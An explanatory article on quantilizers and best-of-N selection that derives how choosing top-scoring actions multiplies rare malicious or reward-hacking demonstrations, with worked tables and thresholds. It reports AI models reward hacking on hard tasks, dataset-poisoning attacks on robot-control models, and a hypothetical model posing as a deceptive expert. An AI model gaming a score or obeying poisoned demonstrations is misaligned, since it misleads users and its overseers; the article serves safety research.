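# How a Quantilizer Can Multiply Rare Malicious Human Demonstrations

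## What is a quantilizer, and what does its cost bound promise?

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that ranks the actions people might take by an imperfect score, then picks one at random from the top of the ranking, such as the best 1%. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to the maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action. Taylor presented the idea at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2016. The proposal includes a theorem, the cost bound, that limits the harm the score fails to measure. On average, a quantilizer does at most a fixed multiple of the unmeasured harm that people would have done in its place.

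Maximizers go wrong when the score leaves out something that matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. A program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's workshop paper, gives a higher-stakes hypothetical, a trading agent that earns money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

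### A case with 100,000 recorded actions

Suppose a company keeps 100,000 replies that its support staff have sent to customers, each rated by the customer at the end of the chat. The company wants an agent that answers as well as its best staff, so the agent picks a reply at random from the 1,000 with the highest ratings. A clerk who tells a customer that a fault is fixed when it isn't will often get a very good rating, because the customer doesn't find out until a day later. Say that 100 of the 100,000 replies are false assurances of this kind. If all 100 are among the top 1,000, the agent gives a false assurance one time in ten, compared with one time in a thousand for the staff.

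The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which actions would occur before any selection. In this example, every recorded reply has probability 1/100,000; in a larger system, the probabilities might come from a model trained on the recordings. The *proxy* is the score that ranks the actions, here the customer's rating, and it measures only part of what the company wants. The *selected fraction*, q, is the top-scoring share of the base distribution from which the agent picks, here 0.01. An action's *hidden cost* is the harm it does that the proxy doesn't measure.

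A *malicious demonstration* is a demonstrated action that does harm or exploits the proxy, whatever the motive. A clerk's action can count as malicious even if the clerk believed that the fault was fixed. The *contamination rate*, ε, is the share of the base distribution made up of malicious demonstrations, which is 0.001 in the example.

### Why start from human behaviour

Taylor's scheme works with any base distribution. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, and most later writing has kept to it because people rarely do catastrophic things. Suppose a person in some job would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, and the proxy happens to rate that action above all others. A maximizer takes it every time, while an agent that picks from the top 1% of human actions takes it at most once in ten thousand decisions.

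The main attraction is that nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance. MIRI gives the example of an AI system tasked with curing cancer. One way to cut cancer rates is to raise the rate of some other terminal illness, so that people die of that first. A carelessly stated goal might give this plan a high score. But hardly any human would attempt it, so its probability under the base distribution is tiny, and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to choose it.

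Carey states the underlying assumption in terms of a teacher, who may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly. Formally, the assumption is that the demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k per action. The company in the example never told anyone "do not lie to customers" and relies on its staff seldom doing so.

The selected fraction, q, sets how far the agent departs from the people it copies. With q = 1, the quantilizer picks from the entire base distribution, which is imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only actions with some probability under the base distribution. With 100,000 recorded replies, the smallest meaningful q is 1/100,000, and at that setting the agent always sends the best-rated reply. The useful values of q lie between these extremes, where the agent does better on the proxy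 than a typical person and stays within a known distance of human behaviour.

### No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier

The cost bound rests on a simpler fact about single actions. Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, U(a) for its proxy score, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Following Carey, let the threshold M be the lowest score such that the actions scoring above M hold at most a share q of the base distribution. Then:

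- an action that scores above M has Q(a) = p(a)/q;
- an action that scores below M has Q(a) = 0;
- the actions that score exactly M share whatever probability is left over.

Carey allows any order among tied actions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to p(a), and the proof below uses that rule.

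To prove that Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action, we only need to check actions that score exactly M, because the two sides are equal above M and the left side is zero below it. Let H be the share of the base distribution that scores above M and T the share that scores exactly M. By the choice of M, H is at most q, and H + T is at least q, since otherwise M would have been set lower. The actions above M receive H/q of the agent's probability, which leaves (q − H)/q for the tied actions. This remainder is at most T/q. Each tied action receives the fraction p(a)/T of it, so its probability is at most p(a)/q.

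Suppose that 700 of the 100,000 replies have ratings above 98 and another 600 have exactly 98. The selected fraction holds 1,000 replies. Each of the 700 gets probability 1/1,000, which is 100 times its base probability. The remaining 0.3 of the probability is split equally among the 600 replies rated 98, so each gets 1/2,000, or 50 times its base probability, and no reply exceeds the factor of 100.

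### From single actions to expected cost

Let c(a) be any cost function that is never negative. Nobody needs to know what it is, and in practice nobody does, because it stands for the harms that the designers failed to put in the proxy. Multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_p[c]

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. This factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, the figures in MIRI's announcement. The bound holds for a single decision, and an agent that quantilizes afresh at every step of a long task can exceed it over the whole task.

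The theorem also bounds the probability that the quantilizer picks a malicious demonstration. If c(a) = 1 for every malicious demonstration and 0 for everything else, the expected cost of the base distribution is the contamination rate ε, so this probability is at most ε/q. In the support-desk case, the bound is 0.001/0.01, or 10%, and the quantilizer picks a false assurance with exactly that probability.

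The proof used the condition that costs are never negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. That condition rules out hidden benefits, and real actions have plenty of those. Carey works out what happens when the proxy can also miss something good, up to some maximum c per action. If the average hidden cost of the demonstrations is k, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost can now be as high as

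k/q + c·(1 − q)/q

The second term can be large even when k is zero. Suppose that nine replies in ten do an unmeasured good worth 1 and the tenth does an unmeasured harm worth 9. The average is zero, so the staff look harmless. If the harmful tenth has the best ratings, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from that tenth, and its expected hidden cost is 9. MIRI's announcement lists a closely related case among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, in which ordinary human actions tend to have either very high or very low value. Carey proves that if the hidden benefits have no ceiling, only exact imitation (q = 1) keeps a guarantee.

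The theorem does not apply exactly to a real system, which, as Carey points out, has only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the selection rule. Sampling alone preserves the factor of 1/q in expectation, because the bound holds relative to the average cost in any given set of recordings, and over many possible sets this average equals the true one. But a single dataset can overrepresent a rare action. An action that people take once in a million decisions may appear once among 100,000 recordings, and if it scores well, an agent with q = 0.01 will choose it once in a thousand decisions, a thousand times the human rate.

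### The same cap in best-of-N sampling

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than something one could build, which is fair for the exact construction. Best-of-N sampling, a close relative, is in current use. It draws N candidate actions from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance that it appears is at most N times its base probability. The cost bound therefore holds with N in place of 1/q, by the same short proof.

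Best-of-N sampling also has this weakness. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) applied it to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, using predicted scores for safety and task success. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too optimistic. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a similar problem in theory for language models. In its worst-case construction, the scoring errors fall on responses that are rare under the base model, which start to be sampled and selected once N is relatively large.

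### Why no other rule scores higher under the same limit

Taylor proved that no rule with the same 1/q guarantee can score higher on the proxy than a quantilizer.

Suppose a rule S for choosing actions satisfies the cost bound for every non-negative cost function. For any action a*, one such function equals 1 for a* and 0 for every other action. Under this function, the expected cost of S is S(a*), the probability that S picks a*, and the expected cost of the base distribution is p(a*). The bound therefore becomes S(a*) ≤ p(a*)/q. This holds for every action, so S obeys the cap. The cap also implies the cost bound, as shown earlier, so the two conditions are equivalent.

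The quantilizer is the rule that achieves the highest expected score the caps allow. It gives the top-ranked action all the probability its cap permits, then does the same for each action down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. Each unit of base probability becomes 1/q units of the agent's, so the total reaches 1 when the actions included hold a share q of the base distribution. Any other rule puts some probability on a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, and moving that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected score.

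Carey restates the result in terms of guaranteed performance, meaning expected proxy score minus the worst hidden cost that the assumptions allow. Among rules that raise some action's probability by a factor of 1/q and none by more, no rule has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. A rule that gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because the demonstrations provide no information about that action and its hidden cost could therefore be anything. A common family of methods adds a reward for resembling the demonstrations to the proxy and maximizes the sum, which still selects a single action. Where actions vary continuously, as the force on a robot's joint does, any single action has base probability zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

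This analysis assumes an adversary. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda, describes the quantilizer as optimal against the least convenient cost function that does not assign much expected cost to the average action. When hidden costs fall more or less evenly across the proxy ranking, a quantilizer's expected cost stays near that of the base distribution and far below the bound. That is reasonable to expect when harm is accidental, but much less so when the harmful actions are in the data because they score well or because somebody put them there.

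### The bound multiplies a number that it does not supply

The cost bound limits the quantilizer's expected cost relative to that of the people whose actions it selects from. The theory assumes those people's average hidden cost and does not establish how much harm they do. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, sets the expected cost under the reference distribution, for example the distribution of human choices, to be at most 1. This is a convenient choice of units for the mathematics, but it is not evidence that human choices are safe in any particular job.

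Invented figures show how much the guarantee depends on the assumption. Suppose the average proxy score is 50 for all recorded actions, 80 for the top tenth and 90 for the top hundredth, and that hidden cost is measured in the same units. A quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its average proxy score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden cost of the demonstrations.

| Average hidden cost k | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
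|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.95 | 79.5 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 75 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | −410 |

When the demonstrators do almost no hidden harm, strict selection has the best guarantee of the three. At ten times that level of harm, the milder quantilizer has the best guarantee, and at a hundred times, plain imitation does. The designer therefore needs a decent estimate of k to choose q. The theorem does not help with that estimate, and k is an average over harms that the designer's own score does not measure.

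According to Taylor et al., the main problem with quantilizers is finding a base distribution where a random action from the top 1% should probably solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution should still be safe. These requirements conflict because a distribution wide enough to contain excellent solutions to hard problems is likely to contain some dangerous ones.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers the most natural way to build a base distribution: training a generative model on human actions or writing and sampling from it. Jermyn sets a demanding standard, that one should be able to sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and notes that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes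 it more dangerous. Quantilizing by sampling is also inefficient, since an agent needs about 100 samples to find one action in the top 1%. This gives it under seven bits of selection, or fewer than seven successive halvings of the set of possible actions.

A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the larger vulnerability is a training distribution that was never safe, and that it matters rather little how much filtering multiplies rare actions. The two concerns seem hard to separate, because the bound, ε/q, depends on both. A factor of 100 is tolerable when one action in a billion is disastrous, but much less so when one reply in a thousand contains a false assurance. When ε reaches q, the upper bound on the chance of a malicious choice is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

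### How malicious demonstrations get into the data

Sabotage is the most obvious way for malicious demonstrations to enter a dataset. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies systems that learn to act by copying demonstrations. The attacker can alter the dataset but can't control the model trained on it, and plants a visual cue so that, for instance, a self-driving car accelerates at a red light when the cue appears. The altered share can be small. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack on a robot-control model that replaced five of 500 demonstrations. Someone who wanted to corrupt a quantilizer wouldn't need the cue. They could just submit harmful actions that score well on the proxy, because the quantilizer would rank those actions at the top.

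Skilled people take shortcuts even when they mean no harm. An experienced technician who skips a safety check finishes sooner than a colleague who performs it, so if the proxy is speed, skipping the check looks like expertise. Taylor et al. criticize existing methods of learning from human behaviour for assuming that demonstrators pursue a coherent goal, when real people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral. Incompetence alone is a mild problem for a quantilizer because clumsy actions mostly score badly and drop out, whereas competent misconduct scores well and stays in.

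People also exploit a score once they know what it is. A teacher whose pay depends on test results can drill the class on last year's questions. Carey's example is the Atari game Video Pinball, where a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to keep it there, collecting points indefinitely without playing the game normally. If the game score is the proxy, recordings of that trick will rank high. The risk grows when demonstrators learn that their recordings will train an agent, or that their pay depends on the same score.

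The demonstrator may be another model instead of a person, since developers often train one model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task), collected about 16,000 such outputs. In the filtered final dataset, about 1.2% of the traces from OpenAI's o4-mini were reward hacks. A model that learned from real people can also produce bad actions of its own. Jermyn imagines asking a language model for a good person's plan and getting the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for an exceptionally capable person's plan raises the odds of a harmful one, and with enough samples the model may play a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert.

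## How does selecting the top fraction multiply a rare malicious action?

How often a quantilizer picks a malicious action depends on how common such actions are in the data and how well they score. Elementary algebra gives the exact relationship.

### The malicious share after selection is ε·t/q

Let t be the share of malicious actions that reach the selected fraction. Of 100,000 recorded actions, 100,000·ε are malicious, and 100,000·ε·t of those reach the top. The selected fraction holds 100,000·q actions in all, and the quantilizer picks one of them at random. The probability that it picks a malicious one is therefore

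ε·t/q

The amplification factor is this probability divided by ε, the malicious share before selection:

t/q

In the support-desk case, t was 1 and the factor was 100. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 customers who received a false assurance discovered the lie before they gave a rating. Then only 40 false assurances reach the top fraction, so t is 0.4 and the factor is 40. The agent gives a false assurance 4% of the time.

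The factor is at most 1/q, because t is at most 1. This matches the cap proved earlier for single actions. The factor is also at most 1/ε, because the malicious share after selection can't exceed 100%. If malicious actions make up 5% of the data, no selection rule can multiply their share by more than 20, and at 20 every action the agent takes is malicious. So when ε is high, a low factor doesn't mean the agent is safe.

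*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the second ceiling matters. A model gives one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The score mixes real acceptability with a spurious feature, and the 2% output gets the highest score mainly because of that feature. Quantilizing with q = 2% would pick that output every time, multiplying its probability by 50, and no stricter setting could raise it further. Under the original probabilities, the score still correlates positively with acceptability, so a designer who checked it on ordinary outputs would find that it worked.

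When t is smaller than q, the factor is below 1 and selection makes malicious actions rarer. Suppose the company asks for ratings a week after the chat, when customers know whether the fault is fixed, and only two in a thousand false assurances reach the top 1%. The factor is then 0.2, so the agent gives false assurances a fifth as often as the staff do.

Selection multiplies the odds of picking a malicious action rather than an honest one by t/h, where h is the share of honest actions that reach the selected fraction. While malicious actions are rare, h is close to q, so t/h is close to the amplification factor. Lowering the scores of honest actions raises t/h as much as raising the scores of malicious ones by the same amount.

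A single value of t can hide large differences between kinds of misconduct. Suppose 90 of the 100 malicious replies are clumsy and get poor ratings, while the other ten are polished and all reach the top 1%. Selection removes the clumsy replies and makes the polished ones 100 times more common, though the overall factor is only 10. Anyone judging the danger from a random sample of the original 100 would see mostly clumsy replies.

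### Scores that follow a bell curve

In practice, malicious and honest scores usually overlap, with some malicious actions scoring badly and some honest ones scoring very well. Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same spread but possibly different averages, and malicious actions are too rare to shift the cut-off noticeably.

With q = 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of honest actions. If malicious actions score one standard deviation higher on average, the cut-off is 1.33 standard deviations above their own average, and 9.2% of them score above it. Dividing 9.2% by 1% gives a factor of about 9. The same steps give the other entries.

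| Malicious average, in standard deviations above the honest one | Factor at q = 10% | Factor at q = 1% | Factor at q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 37 | 138 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 75 | 464 |

An advantage of one standard deviation is easy to miss, because a randomly chosen malicious action would outscore a randomly chosen honest one only about 76% of the time. Yet at q = 1%, this advantage makes malicious actions about nine times as common. If malicious actions instead score one standard deviation worse than honest ones, selection multiplies their frequency by about 0.04, removing nearly all of them.

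Tightening the selection multiplies malicious actions more when their scoring advantage is larger. Going from q = 10% to q = 0.1% raises the ceiling on the multiplication factor 100-fold, but the factor itself rises about fivefold for an advantage of one standard deviation and 48-fold for an advantage of three.

The factor also depends on malicious actions being rare. When ε = 1% and malicious actions have an advantage of three standard deviations, they take up so much of the top 1% that they raise the cut-off. This lowers the factor from 75 to about 63, so about 63% of the agent's picks are malicious.

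Selection can also multiply malicious actions that score no better on average. For example, a salesperson who bluffs either closes a huge sale or loses the customer. If bluffs have the same average score as honest pitches but twice the spread, 12% of them clear the cut-off at q = 1%, so selection multiplies their share by 12. At q = 0.1% the factor is 61, more than three times the factor for actions that score one standard deviation higher on average but have ordinary spread. Comparing average scores would not reveal this, because the factor depends on the upper tail. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so these figures are illustrations, not predictions for any particular system.

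### Pass/fail scores and hard tasks

Many proxies record only success or failure, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a repair closes the ticket. Let V be the pass rate, the share of all actions, honest and malicious, that pass.

If q is smaller than V, more actions pass than the selected fraction can hold, so it contains only passing actions. A quantilizer that breaks ties at random is equally likely to pick any passing action. If every malicious action passes, the probability of a malicious pick is ε/V and the amplification factor is 1/V. The formula t/q gives the same factor, because random tie-breaking lets a share t = q/V of the malicious actions into the selected fraction. If only a share v of malicious actions pass, the factor is v/V.

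So when q is below the pass rate V, its exact value doesn't affect how much selection multiplies the malicious share. If half of all programs pass their tests, selection at most doubles that share, whether q is 1% or 0.1%. When q is larger than V, the selected fraction includes all the passing actions and some failures, and selection makes malicious actions that pass 1/q times as common.

This reduction depends on random tie-breaking, which Carey's definition doesn't require. A computer might keep tied actions in the order they arrived. If one contributor's malicious programs come first in the file, they fill the selected fraction first, and the factor can again be as high as 1/q.

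On hard tasks, the factor of 1/V becomes large. A program that has the expected test answers written into it passes however difficult the underlying problem is, while honest programs pass less and less often. If s is the pass rate of honest attempts and all malicious ones pass, then V = ε + (1 − ε)·s. With ε = 0.1%, the results are:

| Honest pass rate | Malicious share of all passing actions | Malicious share of picks by a quantilizer with q = 1% |
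|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 10% |

In the last two rows, the quantilizer looks safer than it is. Fewer than 1% of all actions pass, so most of its picks are failures (80% in one row and 89% in the other). A user would probably discard the failures and ask again until one passed. The middle column gives the malicious share of the actions that user would end up with.

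The table holds ε fixed, but cheating becomes more common as tasks get harder, at least among AI models, whose outputs often serve as demonstrations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzles with built-in exploits and found that most of them cheated more as the puzzles got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on standard and hard versions of tool-using tasks, and none exploited the hard versions less than the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, though a change that small in one model could be chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, describes a related pattern in training, where models that can tamper with the check succeed most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

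More frequent cheating and a lower honest pass rate both increase the share of exploits among passing attempts, and the two effects compound. Suppose that 1.8% of recorded attempts at a hard task are exploits, that all of them pass, and that one honest attempt in 20 passes. Exploits then make up 27% of the passing attempts. With an exploit rate of 0.1% and an honest pass rate of 50%, the figure was 0.2%. This is a problem for designers because they have the most to gain from selecting the best attempts when people seldom succeed at a task.

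### Best-of-100 against a 1% quantilizer

Best-of-N sampling with N = 100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% share the cap of 100, but they spread the increase over actions differently. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given action when no two actions tie. Let F be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the action, and F⁻ the share that scores strictly lower. The probability is

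F^N − (F⁻)^N

If malicious actions hold all the highest scores, the same reasoning applies to them as a group, with F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − ε. The probability of picking a malicious action is then 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the chance that at least one of the N draws is malicious.

| Contamination rate ε | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer with q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 100% |

At the lower rate, the two are nearly the same. At the higher rate, malicious actions fill the quantilizer's entire selected fraction, so it always picks one. Best-of-100 has a 37% chance of drawing no malicious actions, and it then returns the best honest action it drew. When it draws several malicious actions, it still returns only one.

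Best-of-N isn't always safer than a quantilizer, because it lacks the quantilizer's sharp cut-off. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through an example with continuous scores in which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an action at score percentile y, written as a fraction, by N·y^(N−1). For N = 100, the multiplier is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and about 14 at the 98th, and it falls below 1 only at about the 95th.

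Suppose malicious actions make up 2% of the data and lie exactly between the 97th and 99th percentiles. A quantilizer with q = 1% never picks one, but best-of-100 picks one 32% of the time, which is 16 times their share of the data.

If malicious scores follow a bell curve, best-of-100 and the quantilizer multiply rare malicious actions by similar factors. When malicious actions score one, two or three standard deviations higher on average than ordinary ones, the factors are about 8, 32 and 68 for best-of-100, and 9, 37 and 75 for the quantilizer. A developer who uses best-of-N instead of a quantilizer should expect roughly the same problem.

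### When does a smaller selected fraction help?

The amplification factor measures only how much more often the quantilizer picks malicious actions, but a designer also wants it to pick good ones. Whether a smaller q helps depends on which actions rank just above and just below the cut-off.

Suppose the 100,000 support replies include 97,800 ordinary ones, which each score 50 and are worth 50 to the company. Another 2,000 are excellent and honest, each with a score and a worth of 90. The last 200 are false assurances, which each score 100 but do so much damage that they are worth −100. Each row below gives the averages over the quantilizer's picks.

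| Selected fraction q | Malicious share | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| 2.2% | 9.1% | 90.9 | 72.7 |
| 1% | 20% | 92.0 | 52.0 |
| 0.5% | 40% | 94.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100.0 | −100.0 |

At q = 10%, nearly four in five of the agent's replies are ordinary, so it is hardly better than the staff. Lowering q from there replaces ordinary replies with both excellent replies and false assurances, and the benefit of the former outweighs the harm of the latter. The best setting is 2.2%, where the excellent replies and the false assurances exactly fill the selected fraction. Lowering q further removes excellent honest replies and keeps all the false assurances, until only false assurances remain at 0.2%.

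The average score rises at every step, including the steps that ruin the agent. A designer who sees only the score has no reason to stop at 2.2%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as risk builds, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point past which more selection lowers the true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

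The same rise and fall occurs with real models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-N sampling to a small language model, with a separate model scoring the candidate answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The model produced some wrong answers that scored well, without anyone planting them, and a larger N made it more likely that one would be selected.

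In a worse case, only harmful actions score well. For example, a firm might sell a worthless insurance policy and rank its recorded sales calls by revenue. Every call near the top would have misled somebody. Lowering q always makes the agent more harmful, and raising it only brings the agent closer to the average salesperson. No choice of q fixes this, because misleading customers raises the score.

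One might instead choose among all actions that score within, say, 5% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre picks, but in the table above it would select only the false assurances, since everything else scores 90 or less. It also loses the 1/q guarantee, because the actions within 5% of the best score may be an arbitrarily small share of the base distribution.

### Two proxies with errors in different places

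How much selection a designer can safely use also depends on whether the score overrates something rare or something common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the two cases in an exact calculation with five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
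| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A is nearly accurate for the three common outputs but badly overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B is accurate for most outputs but badly overrates the most common one, which is worthless.

Under proxy A, moderate selection works well. Best-of-N raises the true reward to 0.68 at N = 8, because it mostly returns output c. At N = 100, it returns e 39% of the time, which is 79 times e's base rate, and the true reward falls to 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection. As N grows further, the reward approaches 0.10, the value of e. A quantilizer applied to the same figures peaks higher, at 0.79 with q = 20%, where it picks c 80% of the time. At q = 4%, it picks only d and e, and the reward is 0.36.

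Proxy B has no such useful range. Best-of-2 already returns the worthless output 75% of the time and has a true reward of 0.18. A quantilizer with q = 50% or less returns that output every time and has a true reward of zero. The amplification factor is still only 2, because an output that starts at 50% can at most double. Proxy B resembles a workplace where half the technicians skip a safety check and the score rewards speed, so even very mild selection makes skipping the check universal.

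Wahi also tests a method that can shift probability only in a limited way, as a simplified stand-in for rewriting a model's prompt within a fixed budget. Under proxy A, the restriction helps because it keeps the method from concentrating entirely on output e, and the true reward ends at 0.60. Under proxy B, the true reward ends at 0.04 because the overrated output was already common and a small shift was enough to reach it.

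Staying close to the base distribution is therefore only a partial safeguard. Closeness is often measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a proxy that wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Raising the first output to 70% and cutting the others to 15% each produces a KL divergence of 0.280. Raising the second to 40% and lowering the third by the same amount produces a KL divergence of only 0.013, even though only this change exploits the proxy's error.

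Malicious actions can become much more common within a similarly small KL divergence. Raising their share from 0.1% to 10%, with everything else kept in proportion, produces a divergence of about 0.37. Beirami and colleagues prove an upper limit of about 3.6 for best-of-100, nearly ten times as much. A designer who permits that much divergence would therefore allow a hundredfold increase in malicious actions.

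## What share of malicious demonstrations makes the bound worthless?

The cost bound holds for any base distribution, even one that consists entirely of malicious demonstrations, because it only compares the quantilizer's expected cost with that of the people it copies. But malicious demonstrations raise the base distribution's expected cost, which can make the guarantee useless in three ways. The designers may have assumed too low a base cost, in which case the figure they calculated isn't a bound at all. The true bound may exceed the cost that the operators tolerate. Or it may reach the worst cost that any action can have, so that it rules nothing out.

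### Three thresholds

Let h be the average hidden cost of an honest action and C the cost of a malicious one, which is also the worst cost possible. Let B be the highest average cost that the operators will tolerate from the agent. The base distribution then has an average cost of

h + ε(C − h)

and the bound is this figure divided by q. Each threshold follows from solving for ε. The example in the last column has q = 1%, h = 0, B = 1 and C = 1,000, and its designers assumed a base cost k of 0.005.

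| What goes wrong | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed base cost k is too low | ε > (k − h)/(C − h) | above 1 in 200,000 |
| The bound exceeds the tolerated cost B | ε > (qB − h)/(C − h) | above 1 in 100,000 |
| The bound reaches the worst possible cost C | ε ≥ (qC − h)/(C − h) | 1 in 100 or more |

With h = 0, the last condition becomes ε ≥ q. The same thresholds apply to best-of-N sampling, with 1/N in place of q.

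The support desk, where one reply in a thousand is a false assurance, falls between the second and third thresholds. If each false assurance costs 1,000, the staff's average cost is 1, exactly what the company tolerates. The bound on a 1% quantilizer's expected cost is 100. This is informative because it rules out expected costs between 100 and 1,000, but it is a hundred times what the company tolerates.

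Small honest mistakes also lower the tolerable contamination rate. If honest replies have an average hidden cost of 0.005, the rate halves to about 1 in 200,000. At 0.01 the rate is zero, and above that even a dataset with no malicious demonstrations fails.

Once ε reaches q, a quantilizer's performance guarantee is no better than a maximizer's. Carey proves that a maximizer is guaranteed the highest available score minus the largest possible hidden cost. When a quantilizer's bound equals that largest cost, it is guaranteed only a lower average score minus the same cost, so its guarantee is worse.

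Some real datasets have contamination rates this high. Reward hacks made up 1.2% of the *Countdown-Code* data, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* replaced 1% of the demonstrations. Either rate would make the bound worthless at q = 1%. At q = 10%, the bound on the probability of a malicious pick would be 12% for the first rate and 10% for the second.

An agent can still behave well even when the bound is useless. The malicious share of its picks is ε·t/q, where t is the share of malicious actions that reach the selected fraction, and the bound assumes the worst case, t = 1. If malicious actions score badly, t is small. But the designers can't measure t for the malicious demonstrations they missed, which are the ones that matter because they could delete any they found.

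### No positive rate is safe when harm has no ceiling

With h = 0, the tolerable contamination rate is qB/C, so each tenfold increase in the cost of a malicious action cuts the rate tenfold. If C has no known maximum, no positive ε is guaranteed to be tolerable, because the bound exceeds B whenever C is larger than qB/ε. Raising q doesn't solve this, since even at q = 1, which is plain imitation, the bound exceeds B when C is larger than B/ε.

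The third threshold stays at q whatever C is. One malicious demonstration in a million is therefore far too few to make the bound on probability worthless, but if the possible harm is unlimited, it is enough to break any limit on expected cost. Operators worried about such harms could instead limit the probability of a malicious pick. If they accept at most one malicious pick in ten million decisions and q is 1%, ε must be at most one in a billion.

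Delegation could cause harm without an obvious ceiling. MIRI considers the objection that an agent satisfied with good results might build a maximizer to get them, and answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. That depends on the demonstrations, because an employee who hands a task to an automated optimizer and gets an excellent score for the result adds delegation to the base distribution.

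Staying close to ordinary human behaviour doesn't guarantee a small C. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove roughly that agents are safe if they stay near policies chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe because great harm takes competence. In their example of software that runs a power grid, an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. Human demonstrations lack this protection because a skilled engineer's harmful change already works and has already passed review. Selection by score then favours the harmful changes that were made competently.

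### An average of zero can hide the harm

The thresholds above assume that no action has a hidden benefit. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, Carey's limit of k/q + c·(1 − q)/q applies instead. This follows from the ordinary bound. Adding c to the hidden cost of every action makes every cost nonnegative and raises the base average from k to k + c, so the quantilizer's average is at most (k + c)/q. Subtracting c then gives Carey's limit.

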